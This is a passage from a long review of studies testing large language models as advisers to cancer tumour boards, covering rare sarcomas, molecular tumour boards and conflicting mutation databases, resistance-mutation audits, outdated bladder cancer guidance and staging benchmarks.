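Two other errors are less clear-cut. Ammo and colleagues fault the model for recommending only radiotherapy before surgery for a myxoid liposarcoma, because the patient also qualified for chemotherapy. In the ring trial, 13 of the 21 centres chose that same plan for another patient with a high-grade myxoid liposarcoma. The Aachen pathologist gave the model the lowest mark for diagnosing a malignant nerve sheath tumour when the protein staining was evidence against it. But the study's list of cases gives that diagnosis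 for this patient, so the mistake may be in the invented case.

Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026), in *When AI joins the table*, used real patients. They gave GPT-4o the referral letters of 138 people whose cases the sarcoma board in Tübingen had discussed in 2024, and asked for advice in line with the German guideline. Two sarcoma experts scored how well each part of the advice matched the board's decision:

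| Part of the advice | Average score (0 to 1) | Cases with the lowest mark |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the patient's history and circumstances | 0.89 | 4 of 138 |
| Diagnostic tests | 0.80 | 7 of 129 |
| Order and timing of treatment | 0.79 | 32 of 138 |
| Types of treatment | 0.76 | 16 of 138 |
| Chemotherapy regimen | 0.72 | 18 of 64 |

The model did best on the part where the letter supplied the information and had its lowest average score on the choice of drugs, where it had to rely on training. Sparse training text could explain this pattern. The scoring may also have contributed, since the experts could give half marks for use of the patient's history but not for a chemotherapy regimen. Dehdab and colleagues also ran all the cases in one continuous chat, so details of earlier patients could have affected later answers.

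Dehdab and colleagues found no significant difference between sarcoma subtypes, although the review by Liu and colleagues cites their study as evidence that AI struggles with rare subtypes. The two patients with rhabdomyosarcoma, a cancer of muscle, had the lowest median score, but two patients are too few to establish a pattern.

Both German studies judged the model by the opinions of a single hospital. *The imitation game* (Li, Kalisa and colleagues, 2025) reused the five cases from the ring trial, which provided 21 opinions per patient. Each of four models was given each case 21 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common answer matched the centres' most popular plan in three of the five cases, OpenAI o1's in two, and DeepSeek-R1's and Llama 3.2's in one each.

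Li and colleagues call this suboptimal, but the centres also agreed little with one another. Averaged over the five cases, only 34% of centres had chosen the most popular plan. By that measure Claude and o1 did at least as well as a typical specialist centre, although five cases are too few to support a ranking. The models sometimes proposed plans that no centre had chosen, but this is not strong evidence against them, because centres also chose plans that no other centre did. For a rhabdomyosarcoma behind the knee, the 21 centres proposed 18 different plans, and 15 centres chose a plan that no other centre had chosen.

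The case of a liposarcoma in the groin is stronger evidence against the models. Ten centres recommended both chemotherapy and radiotherapy around the operation. Claude, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually recommended surgery with radiotherapy alone, which no centre recommended in either order. Claude gave this answer all 21 times, but the researchers had set it to answer as predictably as possible, so the repetition isn't evidence that the answer was well founded.

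Part of the gap came from differences in local practice. The most popular plan for the groin tumour, backed by three centres, included regional hyperthermia, which heats the area around the tumour and is not available everywhere. No model proposed that plan. Although the models were prompted to act as experts in Germany, DeepSeek-R1 cited other guidelines more often than the German one.

The models' second choices were more worrying. Asked for the best alternative for the tumour behind the knee, DeepSeek-R1 proposed amputation in 18 of 21 runs, although the German guideline calls for exploring every way of saving the limb first. For another patient, whose abdominal tumour was interfering with stomach emptying, three of the four models usually offered observation as the alternative. A doctor who rejects the first answer and asks for another may get something much worse.

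### Adding guidelines and past cases

Li and colleagues suggest retrieval as a remedy, and some of the same researchers tried a simple form of it. Harbrücker, Menge and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, gave o1 and DeepSeek-R1 the full German sarcoma guideline and 65 real cases of gastrointestinal stromal tumour (GIST), a rare tumour of the gut wall. The advice from o1 mostly or completely matched the board's in 76.9% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 53.8%. Every run included the guideline, so the study does not show how much it helped.

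Of o1's 15 mismatches with the board, two concerned questions for which the guideline had no recommendation. In the other 13, o1 fully followed the guideline only twice, so the board's departures from the guideline explain few of the mismatches. DeepSeek-R1 supported drug treatment before surgery for a bleeding tumour by citing two sections of the guideline, one about drugs after surgery and the other about metastatic disease. Neither section recommended the treatment. Retrieval can fail in this way when no passage fits, because the model may treat the nearest one as if it did.

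Models do fairly well on a rare cancer when the guidelines are clear. Yasser, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, tested five models on anaplastic thyroid cancer, one of the deadliest cancers. They wrote 70 questions from three sets of guidelines, and median accuracy ranged from 4.0 out of 5 for ChatGPT 4.1 to 4.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt allowed "I don't know", but no model used it in 350 replies. Every question had an answer in the guidelines, so the test could not show what the models would do when there was none.

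HemaGuide, a system for blood cancers, addresses that situation. It is an agent, meaning its LLM chooses among several procedures and tools. It follows flowcharts for patients whom guidelines cover. For the others, it searches more than 2,000 earlier board discussions for similar patients, and it has a separate procedure for interpreting mutations. Experienced doctors do much the same when trials are lacking.

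ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026) reports that the LLM agent HemaGuide agreed with the tumor board in 81.8% of 555 cases at a second hospital, covering 47 types of disease. In a month-long trial in which it ran silently alongside a board, it agreed with the board's decisions for 82.8% of 64 consecutive patients. Reviewers found invented facts in 2 of 664 cases. On 45 especially complex cases, the same LLMs agreed with the board more often inside HemaGuide than on their own.

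This is the best evidence so far that software can advise on unusual cancers. HemaGuide could also have scored well by copying one board's habits, but the result at a second hospital makes that less likely. The overall rate combines common and rare blood cancers, so HemaGuide may have done worse on the rarest.

### Complicated patients with many kinds of cancer

Poor results also turn up in patients with common cancers. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions* (Karabuğa, Karaçin and colleagues, 2025) covers a selection of 102 complex cases from a hospital in Ankara. For some patients the guidelines offered no clear path, and others had illnesses that made standard treatment risky. Two-thirds had metastatic disease and almost half had at least two other illnesses, but the most common diagnosis was breast cancer.

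Two oncologists graded the board's plan and GPT-4o's plan for each patient. Agreement between the two plans' grades was low, with a kappa of 0.21 for one oncologist and 0.38 for the other. Kappa here compares the grades rather than the plans, so two quite different plans would count as agreeing if both earned a 4. The first oncologist graded the board's plan higher in 36 cases, the model's higher in 7, and the two equally in 59. The second graded the board's higher in 34 and the model's higher in 11. Both favoured the board overall but graded the plans equally in more than half the cases. The oncologists knew which plan was the model's, which may have helped the board.

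*Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* (Dogan, Bartin and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement in Van, in eastern Turkey. It compared ChatGPT with the board on 100 patients the board was seeing for the first time, most of whom had breast, stomach or oesophageal cancer. According to the study's table of decisions, the model and the board made the same choice for 84 of the 100 patients. The paper reports concordance of 76.4%, a figure that later papers repeat, but this is the kappa value, 0.764, written as a percentage.

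Ten of the 16 mismatches were over whether to operate immediately or give other treatment first, and in eight of those the model recommended immediate surgery. Dogan and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to individual circumstances that the model did not take into account, such as quality of life and the patient's preferences. But the cases they describe suggest that the model mishandled ordinary medical facts, such as a pancreatic tumour that had invaded blood vessels and a stomach tumour that was causing an obstruction. A referral file can contain such facts, and a better model might use them properly.

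Models still struggle on newer benchmarks. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tests them on real board discussions, including those held when standard options have run out. The best models scored 3.43 out of 5 when they answered a single specialist's question, but when they simulated the whole discussion, their conclusions scored only 2.78 for alignment with the real board's.

### Lung cancer as a contrast

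Lung cancer is common and has detailed guidelines. *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) compares advice from GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 OpenAI model, with that of a hospital's multidisciplinary board in Split, Croatia, on 100 consecutive cases. Two oncologists from other hospitals graded the advice without labels showing its source. On the first 50 cases, the model averaged 4.90 out of 5 and the board 4.14. On the next 50, when the board knew about the comparison, the model averaged 4.79 and the board 4.34.

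The grades are weak evidence that the model was better, though it may well have been. The model's score is an average of separate grades for scans, pathology and treatment, while the board received one overall grade. Before the two oncologists reconciled their grades, one gave the board an average of 4.26 and the other 3.30, a wider gap than the one between the board and the model. The model's long, complete answers probably also earned higher marks than the board's brief notes. Thirty-eight of the patients had not yet finished staging, so the right advice for many of them was to do more tests.

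Some of the worst answers here were also about unusual patients. A model recommended immunotherapy for a patient with an aortic aneurysm without discussing the risk. In another case, it recommended a regimen suited to slow-growing neuroendocrine tumours, which arise from hormone-producing cells, for a patient whose tumour was aggressive. Such errors were rare for GPT-5-Thinking. Only 3 of its 100 answers scored 2 or lower for treatment or usefulness, compared with 16 for DeepSeek's model.

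### Rarity, late stage or frailty

The sarcoma studies used older models than the lung study, and their scoring and patients also differed, so comparing the results doesn't show whether rarity explains the difference. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

The largest study with such a comparison, *Assessing the accuracy of the GPT-4 model* (Erdat, Yalçıner and colleagues, 2025), covers 610 patients at another Ankara hospital, 90 of them with sarcoma. Three raters scored from 1 to 4 how well GPT-4's advice matched the board's. The GIST study also allows a comparison by stage.

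| Study and model | Groups compared | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Erdat and colleagues, GPT-4 | Sarcoma and all patients | 3.55 and 3.59 out of 4 |
| Erdat and colleagues, GPT-4 | Metastatic and local disease | 3.61 and 3.52 out of 4 |
| Harbrücker and colleagues, o1 | Recurrent or metastatic and newly diagnosed GIST | 4 and 5 out of 5 (medians) |
| Harbrücker and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | Recurrent or metastatic and newly diagnosed GIST | 2 and 5 out of 5 (medians) |

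Sarcoma made almost no difference to GPT-4's score, which was lower for chest tumours, at 3.41. DeepSeek-R1 did clearly worse on late-stage cancer, while o1's drop was smaller and not statistically significant. Frailty can matter even when a cancer is common and early. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 179 patients with early colon cancer in which ChatGPT-5 agreed with the board less often about patients over 70 or in poor general condition.

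The comparison in Ankara has two weaknesses. When GPT-4 misunderstood a case, the researchers corrected it and asked again, which raised its scores. The hospital also had separate boards for breast, bowel and chest tumours, so the common cancers that reached the general board may have been unusual cases. Two oncologists reviewed the 62 worst matches. One judged 8 of GPT-4's answers inappropriate, attributing all 8 to the rarity of the case and the lack of published guidance. The other judged 16 inappropriate, attributing half to missing information and half to misunderstandings of the case.

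The most likely explanation is that models have trouble when no clear recommendation fits the patient, and rarity is only one reason this happens. A guideline covers newly diagnosed GIST even though it is rare, but there may be none for a woman with a common cancer, such as breast cancer, who also has heart disease and for whom several drugs have failed. Agreement was low in the complex Ankara cases, including those of the breast cancer patients, which is consistent with this explanation.

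Boards also disagree with each other most when guidance is missing, so even a perfect adviser would match any one board less often in such cases. To measure how much of the shortfall is due to the model, researchers need other boards' opinions on the same patients. Among these studies, only the one by Li and colleagues had them, for five patients.

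## Tumour mutations on which the databases disagree

When no guideline recommendation fits a patient, doctors may sequence the tumour's DNA and look for a mutation that an existing drug can target. Some hospitals have a molecular tumour board for this, in which geneticists and molecular pathologists join the oncologists. The board consults public databases that list which mutations make which drugs work or fail. These databases often disagree, so advice can be right according to one and wrong according to another.

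### How a mutation changes a drug's effect

Many cancer drugs block a protein that drives the tumour's growth. The mutation EGFR L858R, found in lung cancer, leaves the protein EGFR switched on, so the tumour may respond to a drug that blocks it. The name means that the amino acid arginine (R) replaces leucine (L) at position 858 of the protein.

The ABL1 mutation T315I makes chronic myeloid leukaemia resistant to imatinib. The drug works by occupying a pocket in an overactive form of the protein ABL1. *Mechanisms of Resistance and Implications for Treatment Strategies in Chronic Myeloid Leukaemia* explains that T315I replaces a threonine in that pocket with isoleucine, so imatinib can no longer form a hydrogen bond with the protein. According to *Chronic myeloid leukemia*, researchers reported in 2001 that six of nine patients who had relapsed on imatinib had this mutation.

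A later drug, ponatinib, still works because it contains a triple bond between two carbon atoms that lets it fit beside the isoleucine, according to *Synergistic effect of asciminib with reduced doses of ponatinib*. Good advice therefore depends on the exact mutation and drug. A model that has learned only to match imatinib with ABL1 will recommend imatinib to patients it cannot help.

### What the databases record

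Expert curators read the literature and turn it into database entries. An entry typically gives a gene, an alteration, a type of cancer, a drug, the direction of the effect (sensitivity or resistance) and an evidence level. OncoKB comes from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the hospital that trained Watson. CIViC is a community project that outside experts contribute to.

In *A harmonized meta-knowledgebase of clinical interpretations of somatic genomic variants in cancer*, Wagner, Walsh and colleagues (2020) combined six such databases and found that 76.6% of the variants and 83% of the supporting publications appeared in only one of them. Some of this mismatch came from naming, since papers describe the same change in the gene ERBB2 in at least three ways. But the databases also differed in content. For that ERBB2 change in lung cancer, OncoKB listed evidence that the drug neratinib works, while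 JAX-CKB, the Jackson Laboratory's database, predicted resistance. OncoKB's entry covered cancer-causing ERBB2 mutations as a group, while JAX-CKB's covered only this one, and they cited different papers, so both may have been fair summaries of what their curators had read.

Li and Warner (2020), in *A Review of Precision Oncology Knowledgebases*, advise oncologists to consult several databases. This fills some gaps. Wagner and colleagues found potentially relevant entries for an average of 33% of patients when using a single database, and for 57% when using all six. But consulting more databases doesn't settle what a doctor should do when the entries conflict or when none of them quite applies.

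Gharaybeh and Al-Sukhun (2026), in *Making sense of commercial genomic reports in oncology*, describe a 75-year-old woman in Jordan with pancreatic cancer who could not tolerate chemotherapy. Her tumour had extra copies of the gene KIT. OncoKB listed this as likely to promote cancer, and CIViC had evidence for drugs against KIT, but mainly in other cancers. These entries are compatible, since neither database had evidence for treating pancreatic cancer this way, but Gharaybeh and Al-Sukhun call them a conflict. They gave her imatinib, which blocks KIT, and the disease was stable for five months before it progressed, though it is impossible to tell from one patient whether imatinib kept it stable.

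*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) points out that better language models are unlikely to resolve conflicts already present in the evidence, and may simply retrieve the conflicting evidence and combine it.

### Molecular tumour boards, with and without a model

Human tumour boards also disagree when given the same data. Rieke, de Bortoli and colleagues (2022), in *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data*, compared boards in Heidelberg and Berlin that had received identical data on 40 patients with no standard treatment left. Their treatment options overlapped by 66% on average. Agreement was lower where only laboratory evidence supported an option, and the boards had only one of 25 drug combinations in common.

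Patients who received a treatment that both boards had recommended lived longer than the others. This comparison supports only tentative conclusions, because the boards tended to agree where the evidence was strongest and only four patients received a treatment that just one board had suggested.

In early tests on this task, models readily used weak evidence. Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, gave the model 20 cases from the molecular board in Augsburg, Germany. It proposed a median of three treatments per case, compared with the board's one, and relied more often on low-level or laboratory evidence. For a patient with rectal cancer, it suggested cetuximab because of an EGFR mutation that its own answer described as not thoroughly studied. The paper it cited covers a different EGFR mutation, which makes colorectal tumours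 resistant to cetuximab.

Newer models have done better, though again mostly where the evidence is good. Between July 2025 and January 2026, a national molecular board in India, set up by a society of oncologists in Tamil Nadu, compared its conclusions with those of four chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT up to 5.2. On 80 cases, the chatbots agreed with the board 55% to 88% of the time, and each agreed more often when the evidence level was higher. The comparison left out the other 28 cases, probably because many had no main molecular pathway to target, so the figures exclude some of the hardest patients. The chatbots hallucinated between 36% and 49% of their citations. Retrieval does not always prevent this. In *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, Berman (2025) connected an old Llama 2 model to PubMed, an index of medical papers, and the model still invented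 17% of its references.

### An audit of resistance mutations

A resistance paper was cited in favour of cetuximab, which raises the question of how often models recommend a drug when the patient's mutation makes the tumour resistant to it. In *From Mutation to Medication*, Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) took 1,464 resistance entries from five databases: CIViC, OncoKB, JAX-CKB, the Cancer Genome Interpreter (CGI) and the Molecular Oncology Almanac. Their controls were entries from the same databases for mutations that make the tumour sensitive to the drug.

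Each entry became a short case in which the board is considering a named drug for a 62-year-old patient whose metastatic cancer has a named mutation. The model has to judge whether the drug suits that mutation by answering "strongly recommend", "consider", "insufficient evidence" or "do not recommend". The first two answers count as endorsing the drug. Ten models gave 58,910 judgments, including those from the follow-up experiments.

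The cases did not include earlier treatment or general health, which a real board would want to know. They test whether a model's advice takes account of a recorded resistance finding, so a model could pass and still give poor advice about an actual patient.

Models endorsed the drug in 21.8% to 81.4% of CIViC's 312 resistance cases. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate, but it also endorsed 82.3% of the controls. It approved most drugs whatever the mutation, so its high rate is not evidence that it misinterpreted the resistance mutations. A low rate can also be misleading. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, endorsed 34.6% of resistance cases, compared with 54.2% for GPT-4o, but MedGemma answered "insufficient evidence" to half of all the CIViC cases, including controls.

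Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore measured how much more often a model endorses controls than resistance cases. They made the comparison within groups of cases that share a gene and an evidence level, and then averaged over the groups:

Δ = Σ n(S − R) / Σ n

The matched difference is the average of S − R across groups, weighted by n, where S is the percentage of a group's controls that the model endorsed, R is the percentage of the group's resistance cases that it endorsed, and n is the number of resistance cases. Suppose one group has 10 resistance cases, and a model endorses 80% of the controls and 20% of the resistance cases, a gap of 60 points. Another group has 30 resistance cases and a gap of 10 points. The matched difference is (10 × 60 + 30 × 10) / 40, or 22.5 points. A model whose answers didn't depend on the direction of the effect would score about 0, and a perfect one would score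 100.

Matching on the gene matters because some genes are well known for their associated drugs. MedGemma scored +23.0 when the researchers matched on evidence level alone, but +4.1 when they also matched on the gene, so most of its apparent skill came from telling genes apart.

| Model | Resistance cases endorsed | Resistance cases strongly recommended | Controls endorsed | Matched difference (points) |
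|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7% | 4.5% | 70.1% | +39.7 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8% | 11.9% | 68.2% | +38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 20.8% | 69.4% | +35.9 |
| o4-mini | 21.8% | 13.8% | 61.7% | +29.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6% | 22.8% | 79.4% | +23.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.3% | 8.0% | 71.1% | +21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 5.8% | 79.9% | +16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 15.4% | 86.8% | +5.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 34.6% | 26.3% | 58.9% | +4.1 |
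| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% | −2.1 |

The bottom three scores are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The order of models with neighbouring scores means little, because it changed when the researchers sampled some of the models again.

The measure is also exploratory. Ashrafi and Daneshjou chose it after seeing the results of their preregistered test, which found a significant effect for only three of nine models. The broad contrast between the top and bottom of the table remained whichever single gene they removed, so it is probably real.

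Most of these models were old by the time of the audit. GPT-5 separated the two kinds of mutation better than the GPT-4 models did, which suggests that newer models are better at this, though not necessarily safer. GPT-5 strongly recommended a drug in 11.9% of resistance cases, twice as often as GPT-4o, which hedged more.

### Weak evidence and a second database

Ashrafi and Daneshjou put all the entries on one scale, from A (findings that guidelines or regulators accept) to D (laboratory work alone). For eight of nine models, the gap between controls and resistance cases in CIViC narrowed as the evidence weakened. Claude Opus 5's gap was 60 points at level B, 51 at level C (case reports) and 21 at level D. In JAX-CKB, the three models tested had gaps of 89 to 100 points at level A and no measurable gap at levels C and D, which contain 954 of that database's 998 resistance cases.

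One explanation is that models sensibly give little weight to laboratory findings. Ashrafi and Daneshjou reject this explanation because the level D controls also rest on laboratory findings, yet models still endorsed them more often within CIViC. However, the explanation is hard to rule out on those grounds. A model that ignored laboratory evidence altogether would treat both groups alike and show no gap.

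The reference standard also gets less reliable at the lower levels. When Ashrafi and Daneshjou looked up CIViC's 312 resistance cases in OncoKB, they found a relevant assessment for 175, and only 41 of those confirmed resistance. OncoKB confirmed 12 of the 40 cases at level B but only 8 of the 143 at level D. For the other 134 assessed cases, OncoKB did not list resistance at the levels the researchers counted. OncoKB's curators may have thought the evidence too thin to record, so these cases don't necessarily contradict CIViC.

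In the 41 cases where both databases agreed, four models from three companies each endorsed the drug at most once. One of them, GPT-4.1, had endorsed the drug in 35.3% of all the CIViC resistance cases, so much of its apparent failure concerned mutations on which the experts had not clearly agreed. Other models still did badly. Qwen endorsed the drug in 95.1% of the 41 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly recommended it in 39.0%. The 41 cases involve only eight genes, so the exact rates are uncertain.

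The raw rates also depend on the database. GPT-4.1 endorsed 35.3% of resistance cases from CIViC but 8.8% of those from CGI. Part of this fourfold drop came from the model endorsing less often overall, since its endorsement of controls also halved, from 71.1% to 35.3%. No clinicians judged the cases, so the rate a human board would have scored is unknown.

### Entries that reverse their meaning

Some database entries become false when software reads only the structured fields. A simple extraction produced an entry stating that ABL1 T315I makes ponatinib fail, though ponatinib is a treatment for exactly that mutation. Another entry listed BRCA1 mutations as a reason to avoid olaparib, though they are the reason to give it. The source text said that *secondary* BRCA1 mutations, which arise later in a tumour that already has a BRCA1 mutation, may cause resistance, but the extraction omitted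 that condition.

A model that correctly recommended olaparib would have failed such a case. Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore removed resistance entries that named a gene but no particular alteration, and those whose description included a word such as "secondary", "acquired" or "compound". This cut the Molecular Oncology Almanac's resistance cases from 88 to 20 and CGI's from 226 to 113, but removed none from CIViC. A program applied the rules and no clinician checked the remaining cases, so the number of faulty cases still in the test is unknown. A retrieval tool that used the same fields without such checks would pass the same errors to a model as evidence.

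### A false conclusion and the right evidence

Ashrafi and Daneshjou also asked seven of the models directly whether each CIViC mutation causes resistance to the drug. The models answered yes in 63% to 88% of cases, but some recommended the drug anyway. GPT-4o-mini answered yes most often, but endorsed the drug in 78.3% of those cases.

The researchers then repeated those cases with a sentence that quoted the model's earlier conclusion, and again with a sentence that falsely attributed the opposite conclusion to it:

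| Model | Drug endorsed, no conclusion quoted | With its own conclusion | With the opposite conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 0.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.6% | 2.1% | 84.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.6% | 2.4% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 0.4% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 3.5% | 16.7% |

Most models also followed the false reminder, as the last column shows, so the experiment does not establish that models give better advice because they are reminded of what they know. The prompt also told models to reflect the evidence for the specific mutation, but that instruction alone changed endorsement by less than one point on average.

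Medical records contain many earlier conclusions, some of them wrong, so this could matter in practice. The experiment covered only conclusions attributed to the model itself, and a doctor's mistaken note might have more or less influence.

Supplying the correct database entry helped all seven models. Their endorsement of resistance cases fell to between 6.1% and 23.1%, and strong recommendations to between 0.3% and 3.5%. GPT-4o-mini's matched difference rose from +5.3 to +74.1. But the correct entry nearly gives the models the answer, and a real retrieval system would have to find it first. Retrieving an entry on another mutation in the same gene could do harm. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given such an entry, about a mutation that makes a drug work, it endorsed 52.6% of resistance cases, up from 44.6% with no evidence.

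Most of the endorsements that remained after models saw the right entry were "consider", which can be defensible when the evidence for resistance is weak. But models are poor at choosing a middle answer when it is the right one. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 lung cancer cases for *OpenMTB-Audit*. In 60 of them, the drug suited the mutation but the patient was frail or had already had extensive treatment, so the right label was "partially supported". GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each tested with four kinds of prompt, missed that label in 83.3% to 100% of the 60 cases. The version that was most accurate overall missed all of them, calling 31 fully supported and 29 unsupported. A rule-based program missed only 6.7%, but the same team had written both its rules and the labels.

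Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases. The first matched the reference on all 50 and the second on 34. Seven of their 16 disagreements were over missing information. The first wanted to know the patient's fitness and earlier treatment before judging the drug, while the second was content with the molecular evidence. The cases in the resistance audit gave neither fitness nor treatment history. A model that declined to endorse a control for that reason would have lost points, even though the first oncologist had the same objection.

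## A withdrawn bladder cancer drug and other outdated advice

Medical advice changes, so a model can repeat a recommendation that was sound when it appeared but no longer holds. One example is the advice on sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for metastatic urothelial cancer, which begins in the lining of the bladder or urinary tract. In April 2024, the European Association of Urology's *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (Witjes, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) advised doctors to consider the drug for patients whose first treatment had failed. The association dropped that advice from the next edition.

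### How the recommendation came and went

Sacituzumab govitecan is a chemotherapy drug attached to an antibody that binds to tumour cells. In April 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it accelerated approval for urothelial cancer. This kind of approval allows sales on early evidence, on condition that a later trial confirms the benefit.

The early evidence came from a trial with no comparison group. Tumours shrank substantially in 27% of 113 patients, and median survival was 10.9 months, according to *Current Landscape and Evolving Role of Targeted Agents in Urothelial Carcinoma*. That survival time looked promising compared with the 7 to 9 months that Powles (2025) gives for the older chemotherapy drugs.

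The later trial, TROPiCS-04, randomly assigned 711 patients to sacituzumab govitecan or to one of three older drugs. *Overcoming resistance in advanced urothelial carcinoma* reports that tumours responded in 23% of patients on the new drug and 14% of those on an older one, but that survival did not improve significantly. More patients on the new drug died with neutropenia, a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells, mostly in the first month. Only 21% had received preventive treatment for it, which may partly explain the disappointing result.

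CancerNetwork's *Gilead Sciences to Withdraw Sacituzumab Govitecan Bladder Cancer Approval Status* dates Gilead's first update on the trial to 30 May 2024. On 18 October, Gilead (2024) announced that it would withdraw the US approval for urothelial cancer because the trial had missed its main goal of longer survival. EAU's *Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (2025) says that recommendations for the drug were removed because of the US withdrawal. The 2026 edition also cites the trial.

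The new edition came out in March 2025, so for about nine months the current European guideline suggested a drug that had failed its confirmatory trial. A model that followed the guideline perfectly would have suggested it too.

### An outdated answer with real references

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* to illustrate the danger of old training text, though they did not run a model on it. For a patient whose cancer has progressed after platinum chemotherapy and immunotherapy, a model trained on text from early 2024 could well suggest sacituzumab govitecan, cite the European guideline, quote the 27% response rate and mention the FDA approval.

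All of that was true in early 2024, and the answer is wrong only because it leaves out a later trial. A doctor who checked the references would find real documents that support the advice, so this error is harder to catch than an invented citation. The patient could develop severe neutropenia, which Gilead reports in 49% of people treated with the drug, without any proven gain in survival.

A model that followed the 2024 guideline closely would still have ranked the drug low. Witjes and colleagues rated the recommendation "weak" and their advice to offer such a patient another drug, enfortumab vedotin, "strong". A model could also make the opposite mistake. Gilead withdrew the drug only for urothelial cancer, and its US approvals for two types of breast cancer still stand, but a model that had learned only that the drug lost its approval might wrongly steer a breast cancer patient away from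 it.

### Training text without dates

A model can give old advice even about changes that happened before its cut-off, the date at which its training text ends.

One reason is that models are trained on more text about an old treatment than about the one that recently replaced it. Platinum chemotherapy was the standard first treatment for metastatic urothelial cancer for more than 20 years, until two trials presented in October 2023 "finally upended" it (EAU, 2024). A model built in 2024 would have been trained on two decades of papers, textbooks and exam questions about the old standard and a few months' worth about the new one.

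Training also doesn't attach a date to each statement. The same numerical weights must predict both a 2005 textbook and a 2025 guideline. Unless the text mentions a year, their conflicting recommendations become competing associations, and the more common one probably has the advantage.

Outdated advice seems to account for a minority of model errors. In *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu et al., 2025), experts put 345 questions to 13 models and collected 96 confirmed errors, 13 of which were outdated recommendations. Only 11 of the 96 errors concerned cancer, so the share in oncology could be quite different.

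### Temporal awareness

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can match advice to the period when it applied. They searched an archive of medical papers and found 3,411 series of guidelines in which one organisation had revised its advice on one topic. They used the differences between versions to write 721 multiple-choice questions covering all of medicine. Each question offers the current recommendation, an older one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

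GPT-4.1 chose the current recommendation 71.1% of the time and the older one 17% of the time. For GPT-5, the figures were 70.7% and 15%. Both models were less accurate on newer guidelines, but accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp drop at the training cut-off. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer advice appears less often in training text, which fits the bladder cancer example, but they did not examine any training text. A model may also be able to guess a new recommendation from the trials that preceded it, which would make any drop smaller.

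The models did much worse when the question named the year of the older guideline and asked what it had recommended. Their accuracy was between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on current advice. GPT-5 fell from 79.7% to 37.7%. (The paper gives GPT-5's score on current advice as both 70.7% and 79.7%, without explaining the difference.) Patients rarely need superseded advice, but the result suggests that the models had not reliably linked recommendations to dates.

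A more direct test used topics with exactly two versions of a guideline. The researchers took one statement from each version and asked the model, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether it agreed with the statement according to the latest guideline that year. Correct answers would switch from the old statement to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did so for 3.6% of topics and GPT-4.1's for 1.8%. For 78.2% of topics, GPT-5's answers followed no coherent pattern.

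This test is strict, because each topic requires 54 consistent answers, but a model can also do well on it for the wrong reason. MedGemma 4B had the fewest incoherent patterns of the five models, largely because it agreed with both statements in every year for 52.7% of topics.

Some of the benchmark's "current" guidelines are from as early as 2008, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their series are incomplete because they could use only papers with free full text. Some answers scored as current may therefore be outdated.

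### Staging rules that change

Staging rules also change, and a different stage can mean a different treatment. Huang and colleagues describe a patient with a 3.5-centimetre lung tumour and cancer in several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. Until the end of 2024, this cancer was stage IIIA under the American staging manual, and drug treatment followed by surgery is a common option for that stage. Since January 2025, the manual has distinguished between spread to one group of these nodes and spread to several. This cancer is now stage IIIB, for which the usual treatment is chemotherapy with radiation, without surgery.

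Huang and colleagues built SEER-Bench to test cancer staging, using records from SEER, a US cancer registry. Its 1,992 cases cover 16 groups of cancers. Each case leaves out one part of the staging, such as the N category, and the model has to work it out. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the systems listed, at 67.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 65.6% and GPT-5.4 at 65.1%. All three now have successors.

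Outdated knowledge probably explains only some of the errors. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 54.5% on cases where the staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions and 62.6% where they had changed less. It therefore got more than a third of the cases wrong even where the rules were fairly stable.

SEER-Bench may also be a weak test of the newest rules. Its registry data cover patients diagnosed from 2000 to 2023, before the change in lung staging, and its correct answers come from the stages in those records. Physicians checked every case against the latest guideline and discarded any whose text conflicted with the registry, which may have removed the patients whose stage had changed.

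### Retraining, retrieval and editing

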